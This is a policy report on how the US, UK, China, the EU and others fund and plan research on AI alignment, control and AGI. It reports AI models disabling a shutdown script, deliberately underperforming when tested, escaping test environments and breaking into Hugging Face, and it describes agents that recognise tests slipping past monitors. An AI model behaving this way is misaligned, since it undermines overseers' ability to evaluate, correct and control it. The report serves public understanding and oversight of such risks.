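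The committee adopted two amendments on research, which the House Science Committee lists. One adds work on explainability and interpretability. The other instructs CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI. This assessment is directly relevant to superintelligence because, if AI could do most of the work of improving AI, progress might no longer depend on how fast human researchers can think, and governments would have less time to respond.

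By 17 September, the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte said that Congress could combine it with related bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That could create a new problem, because the original package would also override some state AI laws for three years, which was its most contested provision. A separate Senate bill, S. 3952, also has a subtitle on the centre.

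Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats are set to take control then, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. They would have little reason to oppose this bill, since every committee Democrat who voted supported it, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, favoured the $100 million.

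### Research under other names

Congress named AGI when it ordered the creation of the Pentagon's planning committee, but that committee does not give grants. The research programmes refer to such systems less directly, if at all. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page uses the new federal label but covers the agency's AI research in general.

| Programme | Money | Closest reference to AGI or superintelligence |
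|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | $20 million announced | systems that "acquire new capabilities" |
| AI Forge, from 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | "future, more capable AI systems"; systems that exceed human expertise |
| CAISI, current remit | $10 million a year | none, since "Super Intelligence" in its name means all AI |
| CAISI, under the House bill | $20 million a year authorised | autonomous AI research and development |

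Research can be useful for AGI without mentioning it, but some will be more useful than the rest. Work on robustness often assumes that a system fails because it meets something unfamiliar, as a self-driving car might on a flooded road. That assumption doesn't cover a model that hides what it can do. The AI Forge questions on sandboxes, gamed tests and autonomous research do allow for a system that works against its overseers, so they best qualify as preparation for AGI. They are also the newest, and work on them has produced the fewest results so far.

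Changes of administration have affected missions more than budgets. CAISI received the same $10 million under Biden and Trump, but the Trump administration took "safety" out of its name in 2025. In May 2026, NIST also took the word out of the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises on AI measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces that change to the Action Plan. Yet the plan also ordered DARPA to fund research that safety specialists had long wanted.

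A new president could easily end AI Forge by making no more awards, because the programme is based on a White House plan and its projects last no more than a year. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI firmer protection, because a director could not drop the work on autonomous AI research while the law required it. Congress could still give the centre too little money to do that work well.

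## What research has the British government funded?

Mint's *AI oversight* put the annual budget of Britain's AISI at about £66 million in September 2026, nearly nine times the $10 million budget of America's CAISI. AISI tests models, does its own research and gives grants to outsiders. Unlike most of the American programmes, its best-known grant programme, the Alignment Project, is explicitly about future systems "more powerful than any we have today".

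### How AISI works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers and depends on them for its budget. It calls itself a "startup in the government", meant to combine the authority of the state with the speed and expertise of a private company.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To attract them, it pays some staff outside the usual civil service scale for digital jobs. Its advertisement for a post on the alignment team, *Research Manager*, offered between £49,000 and £145,000.

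AISI's leadership changed in 2026. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set it up, became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left to start a nonprofit. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and a former leader of OpenAI's governance team, gave up her full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

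The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. This lets an outside team find problems while the developer can still fix them or delay the launch. AISI gets this access by working with the companies, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Testing before release may not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

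The AI Security Institute has evaluation teams, an alignment team and red teams, which attack models and their safeguards to find weaknesses. Its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advertised jobs on a new team that will draw on the national security community to work out how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it.

Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute started a Safety Case Team soon after he joined and later split it into several. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a weak model, the argument can simply be that it fails at every task required to do serious damage. A stronger model can do those tasks, so its developer has to show that it would not try to cause harm, or that its safeguards would prevent harm if it did try. Research on alignment and control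 is meant to supply that evidence.

### From "safety" to "security"

The government changed the institute's name in February 2025, shortly after a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* took the change as a sign that Britain was following the American turn towards national security. The government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

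Alignment stayed in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) remit after its name changed. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later, and its *Our Research Agenda* still describes its staff as a team for "AI safety and security research". Its ties to the intelligence services grew, however. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, served as interim director before de Zoete, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen those ties. The institute's interest in present harms therefore narrowed more under the new name than its interest in loss of control.

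### The Systemic Safety Grants

AISI's first grant scheme was mostly about present harms. In May 2024, AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited proposals for research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, banks, power grids and other systems that society depends on. Lead applicants had to be in Britain but could have foreign collaborators.

The AI Security Institute funded 20 of the more than 300 teams that applied for its grants, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute chose the 20. Each received up to £200,000 for about a year's work, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

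The grants covered a wide range of topics. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-generated disinformation could worsen public disorder during a security incident. A University of Nottingham project aimed to design a way to investigate and learn from AI accidents. Other projects looked at AI in courts, high-hazard industries and wearable devices. AISI chose these projects after changing its name, so the change did not immediately end its funding for such subjects.

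A few projects are also relevant to more capable AI. Researchers at Edinburgh and King's College London studied how AI agents behave towards one another, including whether they might collude without being designed to. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang worked on hard choices. Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A system that must always rank its options cannot represent such a case, and may make a choice that a person would have wanted to make themselves.

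### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, proposals had to be about alignment or about control, in the narrow sense of stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to.

The money comes from a coalition:

- Public bodies include AISI, the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main research funder), and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs its own programme called Safeguarded AI.
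- OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are the corporate backers.
- The rest are philanthropies and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, to OpenAI, but does not give the public and private shares of the rest. British taxpayers therefore contributed less than £27 million, but the exact amount is unknown.

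Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, selection had two stages:

1. Applicants sent an expression of interest. AISI checked their eligibility and judged whether the idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.
2. Those on the shortlist spent four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped them to improve the proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full application.

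The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 projects across eight countries.

Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI said that its money would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects that AISI had already vetted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI announced the funding five months after the application deadline, which is consistent with that claim for the first round.

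Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a year or two. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. This protects public money, but it is awkward for a small nonprofit without the reserves to pay salaries in the meantime.

Grantees can also get computing time from Amazon and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI's alignment researchers advise the teams as they design their projects and carry them out. Private investors in the coalition may offer venture capital to teams that want to turn their research into a business.

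### Three of the projects

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building Scientist AI, a system meant to explain things and not to act. Ordinary language models learn from web text that mixes facts, opinions and lies. LawZero wants its system to track where each statement came from and how reliable it is. For example, the system might learn that someone claims a vaccine is harmful without treating the claim as true.

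One part of the system proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system with no aims of its own has no reason to deceive anyone. However, customers want AI that acts for them, so Scientist AI would have to be useful enough to compete with such systems or supervise them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, although AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assess proposals.

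**Rules that reward good behaviour.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI. This branch of economics studies how to write rules for people whose motives are hidden. In a classic example, an auction's highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them, so the auctioneer learns what it is worth to each bidder without having to trust anyone. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want similar rules for AI systems, whose motives are also hard to see.

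They are also studying "memory design", which uses developers' ability to make an AI system forget and has no human equivalent. For instance, an overseer could question a system about a plan, erase its memory of the conversation and ask again. A lying system could not check its earlier answers to keep its story consistent, though it might invent the same lie twice. These methods depend on the system responding to incentives roughly as the theory assumes.

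**Training with a predictable result.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Many settings can score equally well in training but lead to different behaviour later. One model may have learned to give true answers, and another to give answers that its graders like. With today's optimisers, developers find it hard to predict which they will get.

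Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose path through a model's possible settings follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could calculate how likely training is to end in a given region and then change that probability. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether it works on models of a meaningful size, and whether they can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. Steering also requires a way to recognise aligned solutions, which a better optimiser does not provide.

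### The second round that did not open

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the ministry announced the awards in February 2026, both promised a second round that summer. AISI now states in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

One possible reason is that the people who ran the project had left. In June 2026 Irving and two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, announced they were founding Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation, and that more of their AISI colleagues would join them. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to the MATS page *Alex Holness-Tofts*. AISI may also have wanted to see results from the 60 new projects before funding more. The government has not confirmed either explanation.

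Resolution's founders think that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that the companies' experiments are unlikely to show beforehand that it will be safe. They plan to combine mathematical theory with heavy use of AI to do the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a philanthropic award more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Britain helped to assemble a team that could then expand with far more private money than the government had offered. The research may benefit, but AISI has lost some of the in-house expertise that it was set up to provide.

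The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects to run further academic grant programmes. Its notice does not name any, but refers researchers to its grants page. In 2025 that page, *Grants*, offered a Challenge Fund for universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad, with £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund covers subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Its largest grant is a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum, so it is a poor substitute for that project if a team has an ambitious plan.

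### The October 2026 money

AISI's funding has nevertheless grown. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, the government announced another £120 million. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during tests that year. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

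HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over what period AISI will receive the £120 million, although it gives three years for another institute's money. Over three years, the sum would add £40 million a year and raise AISI's annual budget from about £66 million to £106 million. In a single year, it would nearly triple the budget for that year only. The Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards. It does not mention grants, so the announcement does not commit the government to a second round of the Alignment Project.

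According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the £120 million was part of a package worth more than £700 million. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more money for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also mentions a new unit for incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | detecting biological threats and developing treatments, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab |
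| AISI | £120 million | testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | investigating and responding to rogue AI agents |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | studying AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards |

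OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in computing and model credits, twice the government's contribution. According to a government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent nonprofit and will start by working on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

Most of the security money is for defence against people who use AI to attack computers or make biological weapons. The two items most relevant to loss of control are AISI's £120 million, only part of which will go to alignment and control, and the £40 million unit for rogue AI agents, which will deal with incidents after they have begun.

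## What do China, the European Union and other governments fund, alone and together?

Chinese regulators have warned since 2024 that people could lose control of advanced AI, but China publishes little about its spending on preventing this. The European Union publishes its contracts, one of which explicitly covers loss of control. Canada, Singapore and Australia each have an institute with a budget in the tens of millions of dollars, spread over several years. When governments work together, they mostly produce reports, run shared tests and hold meetings, and each country generally pays for its own part.

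### China's official policy

China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of the danger. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 in September 2025 with the country's computer emergency response centre. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI, guided the work. Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories also contributed, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

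The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles. It says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. For example, if an AI agent balanced a power grid, an engineer might have to approve any decision to cut off a district, and could return the whole grid to manual operation with one command. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* notes that the framework also considers the possibility of advanced AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power.

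Loss of control is only one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. But they found that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for use in China. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of technical standards needed to implement the framework, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, purpose and scale of use. Such a standard could give a model a lower risk grade for recommending films than for dispensing drugs in a hospital.

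Circuit breakers work on systems that are run centrally, but Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese open models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face cited in ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). If one of these models proved dangerous, its developer could not switch off the copies. Version 2.0 noted that flaws in an open model spread to systems built on it, but its only remedy was to assess such flaws more thoroughly.

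TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is more specific about how control might fail. It warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself, perhaps at a speed and in directions that people cannot foresee or control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a serious problem for China because its approach depends heavily on evaluations and standards.

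The new version calls for research towards common guidelines on catastrophic risks, but still puts innovation first. It also lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. That is at least partly a trade grievance, so the number of risks listed is a poor measure of China's concern about safety.

China has gone beyond general guidance on AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and calls for users to keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the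 first of its kind in the world.

### The five-year plan and the November statement

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, treats AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In October 2025, the Communist Party's leadership recommended that the plan improve the laws, standards and ethical norms for AI, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. Under the plan, officials are to explore regulatory sandboxes and "trigger-based" regulation. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision before all the usual rules apply. Under trigger-based regulation, officials leave a new product alone until it crosses a defined line.

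In July 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, set out five priorities for AI under the plan. Home-grown innovation came first and safety last, according to etnet's *NDRC: AI Adoption in Key Industries Tops 80%* (2026). Wang said that AI must remain under human control, but the dangers Wang listed were data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information, so "human control" can refer to ordinary regulation.

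On 3 November, Wang announced that the agency was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards can apply while a developer is collecting data and training a model, before the public can use it. This matters for loss of control because a model can do damage during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on companies, the government would allow transition periods and set up sandboxes for particular industries. His announcement did not include money for research.

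### What party media say

The strongest Chinese warning about frontier AI appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival.

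According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the essay does not call for slowing down.

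Most of the essay is about other problems, such as poor countries' lack of computing power, slow international negotiations and export controls. Qing Yuan recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, including climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This might build trust, but it would postpone joint work on the danger the essay treats as most alarming.

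Other party and state outlets have used the danger to criticise the United States. *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Getting Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), an article on *Qiushi*'s website, blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-led approach to AI. It compared OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. It also reported both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI gets completely out of control and Yann LeCun's dismissal of such fears. Yet when American company leaders called for slower development in September, *China Daily* described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

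On 14 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, which speaks for the government, criticised "fearmongering". The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. China can want safeguards and object to a slowdown led by American companies without contradicting itself, but commentary alone is weak evidence of what its ministries will do.

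### What China funds

Evidence about funded research is harder to find. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, has a major programme on making AI explainable and able to cope with unfamiliar tasks. In late 2023, it also included aligning large models with human values in a call for research on generative AI.

*An Analysis of Global AI Governance* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) recommends research on using AI to govern AI and on an international framework for value alignment, as well as work on privacy and transparent algorithms. The article appeared in the foundation's journal, and three of its five authors work for the foundation, but their suggestions don't show that it has awarded any grants.

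The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, works more directly on loss of control. In 2025 its researchers tested models for strategic deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research without supervision. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, who works there, argued in a commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website that framework 2.0 had changed the aim from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

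China does not publish a total for its spending on alignment or loss of control, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with AISI's budget. The number of official warnings is not a measure of spending.

China has a counterpart to AISI, at least for international purposes. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, it describes itself as representing China in dialogue with foreign AI security institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

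The association owes much to prominent academics (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua institute organised its Paris event on AI progress and applications. More than 70 Chinese and foreign participants attended a later workshop. The association plans to continue research on evaluating frontier AI and to promote safety standards, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. AISI, by contrast, employs its own testers and answers to a minister. A foreign government can ask the Chinese association to arrange a meeting, but the association may not be able to speak for regulators or get access to an unreleased model.

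### The European Union

In the EU, the clearest example of public money for studying loss of control is a contract that supports regulation. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for a total of €9.08 million of technical assistance on AI safety, to help it supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act.

The work came in six lots. Five covered types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
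- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- wider risks to society.

The sixth lot was for software the office could use to test AI agents. If the money were split equally, which it need not be, each lot would get about €1.5 million, a little more than the largest single grant from Britain's Alignment Project. Contractors work out how harm might occur and develop evaluations for the office, so the research has an immediate user, which academic projects often lack. But a regulator mostly needs tests that work on today's models, so it has less reason to pay for speculative work on aligning systems that don't exist yet.

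Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, can fund longer projects. It provided about €7.5 million for the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities, institutes and companies that started in 2022. The network studies robustness, privacy and human oversight, so its results may help with more advanced AI even though AGI is not its main subject. In 2025, the Commission invited proposals under Horizon Europe for methods of assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. This call is more relevant to AGI, since regulators have to know what a model can do before they can judge whether people could lose control of it.

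The EU has far larger plans for building AI. In February 2025, the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. That is more than 2,000 times the value of the AI Office's safety contract. Some researchers could use the computers to study safety, but the fund's main purpose is to help Europe compete.

### Smaller national programmes

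**Canada** announced in 2024 that it would spend C$50 million over five years on the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, runs the institute's programme for independent researchers, which gives academics some freedom to pursue longer-term questions. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses.

**Japan** set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and organising red teams. The guides mainly help companies and officials test systems already in use, and do not set out a research agenda on AGI.

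**South Korea** opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. The science ministry included possible loss of control over AI in the institute's remit. But the country's clearest funding commitment, $7.2 million over four years, is for research on AI-generated content.

**Singapore** assigned AI safety research to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, which started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on digital trust. The centre's AI agenda covers testing, safer model design, checks on AI-generated content, and governance. The S$50 million predates this role and also funds work outside AI safety, such as privacy technology.

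**Australia** committed A$29.9 million in late 2025 to set up an institute that would test advanced AI and advise the government. Like Canada, it also contributes to Britain's Alignment Project, so it can fund researchers abroad before the new institute has a large programme of its own.

### The network of institutes

Several governments work together through a network that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

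The network's most practical work is joint testing. If Japan and Canada test the same model and get different results, the model may behave differently in Japanese, French and English, or one team may have set up the test badly. The institutes can work out which explanation is right if they run the same exercise and compare their methods and results. The first exercise used one open-weight model. Later ones covered more languages and then AI agents, including whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. None of these exercises tests directly for loss of control, but governments would need comparable methods if they had to agree that a model was dangerous.

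The network has no large central budget, and members pay their own staff and computing costs. At the first meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million, including the South Korean money, for research on AI-generated content. The funding was meant for problems such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery.

In December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its mission, which originally covered safety research, testing, guidance and a common understanding of risks, now concentrates on the science of measuring what AI systems can do. That is a narrower agenda, since measuring a dangerous ability doesn't produce a way to control it. The change came after the British and American institutes removed "safety" from their names, and probably made it easier for the Trump administration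 to stay involved.

### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers research on controlling AI as well as measuring it. It came out of a conference that Singapore's government supported in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, although China is not in the network of institutes.

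The document divides research by the point at which it could prevent harm:

- **Assessment** means finding out how dangerous a system is, through tests, audits and forecasts.
- **Development** means building a system that does what people intend. Researchers have to specify the right goal, train the system to pursue it and verify the result.
- **Control** means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong, including when the system resists.

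If a company wanted an AI agent to manage its payroll, assessment would mean checking whether the agent can steal money, development trying to make it honest, and control flagging an unusual transfer and freezing the account. The methods can make up for one another's failures unless the same weakness defeats them all. For instance, an agent that recognises tests might appear safe during assessment and then get past a monitor that relies on similar signals.

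The participants also looked for research that competitors could share. Rival countries might both want a reliable way to verify compliance with an AI agreement. They have less reason to share a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. The consensus gives funders a useful list of topics, but it does not rank them all or attach money to them, and governments did not sign it as a treaty. Singapore paid to bring the participants together, but the research still depends on national agencies, companies and philanthropies.

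### Two efforts at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres then announced the panel to the Security Council, along with a global dialogue on AI governance and a fund to help countries develop AI skills, according to Caixin Global's *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025). The assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

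The panel summarises existing research in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. It covers AI's benefits and social effects as well as its dangers, but not military AI. The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work, but the panel has a wider subject and reports to almost every country. The UN secretariat supports the panel. The panel does not fund new experiments, so the quality of its reports depends on research that others fund.

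In 2025 a separate group of experts wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of the assembly's former presidents. The group's chair was Jerome Glenn, who runs a foresight organisation called the Millennium Project, and its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

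They warned that AGI could arrive within the decade and urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on it. They also made four proposals:

1. a global observatory to track progress and give early warnings;
2. an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
3. a UN framework convention on AGI;
4. a study of whether to create a UN agency for it.

An observatory could be fairly cheap because it could begin with published information and voluntary reports. Certification would be much harder because nobody has a test that proves an AGI will remain under control. An agency might end up certifying only that a developer followed the right procedures, which is a weaker assurance. The former presidents have influence but no power to commit UN money, and the assembly has not adopted their report as its own policy. The scientific panel is a separate body whose members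 the assembly appointed.

### The US–China talks

More than 20 countries and regions issued a joint statement on AI safety in September 2026, but the United States and China did not take part, according to Zaobao's *Risk of Losing Control of AI Emerges*. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

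The channel could be useful if an AI system broke into foreign computers without orders. For example, an American company's AI agents might escape a test and enter the control system of a Chinese power station. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could explain what had happened. They might doubt the explanation, since a government that had ordered such an attack could say the same thing. To convince them, American officials might need to share technical records, which could reveal secrets about the model.

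The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the calls. A low threshold could produce so many reports that officials stop paying attention, but a high threshold could delay the warning until after the damage.

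Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the new commitment could be broader. But China's account of the meeting is short, and neither side has published rules showing what the guardrails require.

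The talks have not created a shared research fund. Each government pays for its own officials, and both restrict the technology that researchers could exchange. The US tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In October, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. The proposal exempts technology that is already open source or in published papers, according to Zaobao's *State Council: Strengthen Risk Assessment, Hold the AI Safety Line*. Safety researchers in the two countries can therefore still share published methods fairly easily, but collaborating on the newest models would be harder. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up", because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami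 in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

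## Who in government plans for AGI, and by what methods?

In the United States, two groups of senior officials plan for more advanced AI. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose duties mention AGI by name. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which covers all kinds of AI. Each has a report due in early 2027. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so planners in several countries also use methods that don't depend on predicting the date correctly.

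### The Pentagon committee

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to form the committee. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the department's chief AI officer. Unlike outside experts, people at this level can move money and change military plans, but they have little time to spare.

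The copy of the law in AGORA lists six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any in existence, up to and including AGI.
2. Analyse technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and chips modelled on the brain, and the infrastructure they would need.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders.
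5. Draw up a strategy for adopting such AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries that use advanced AI, and develop ways to counter it.

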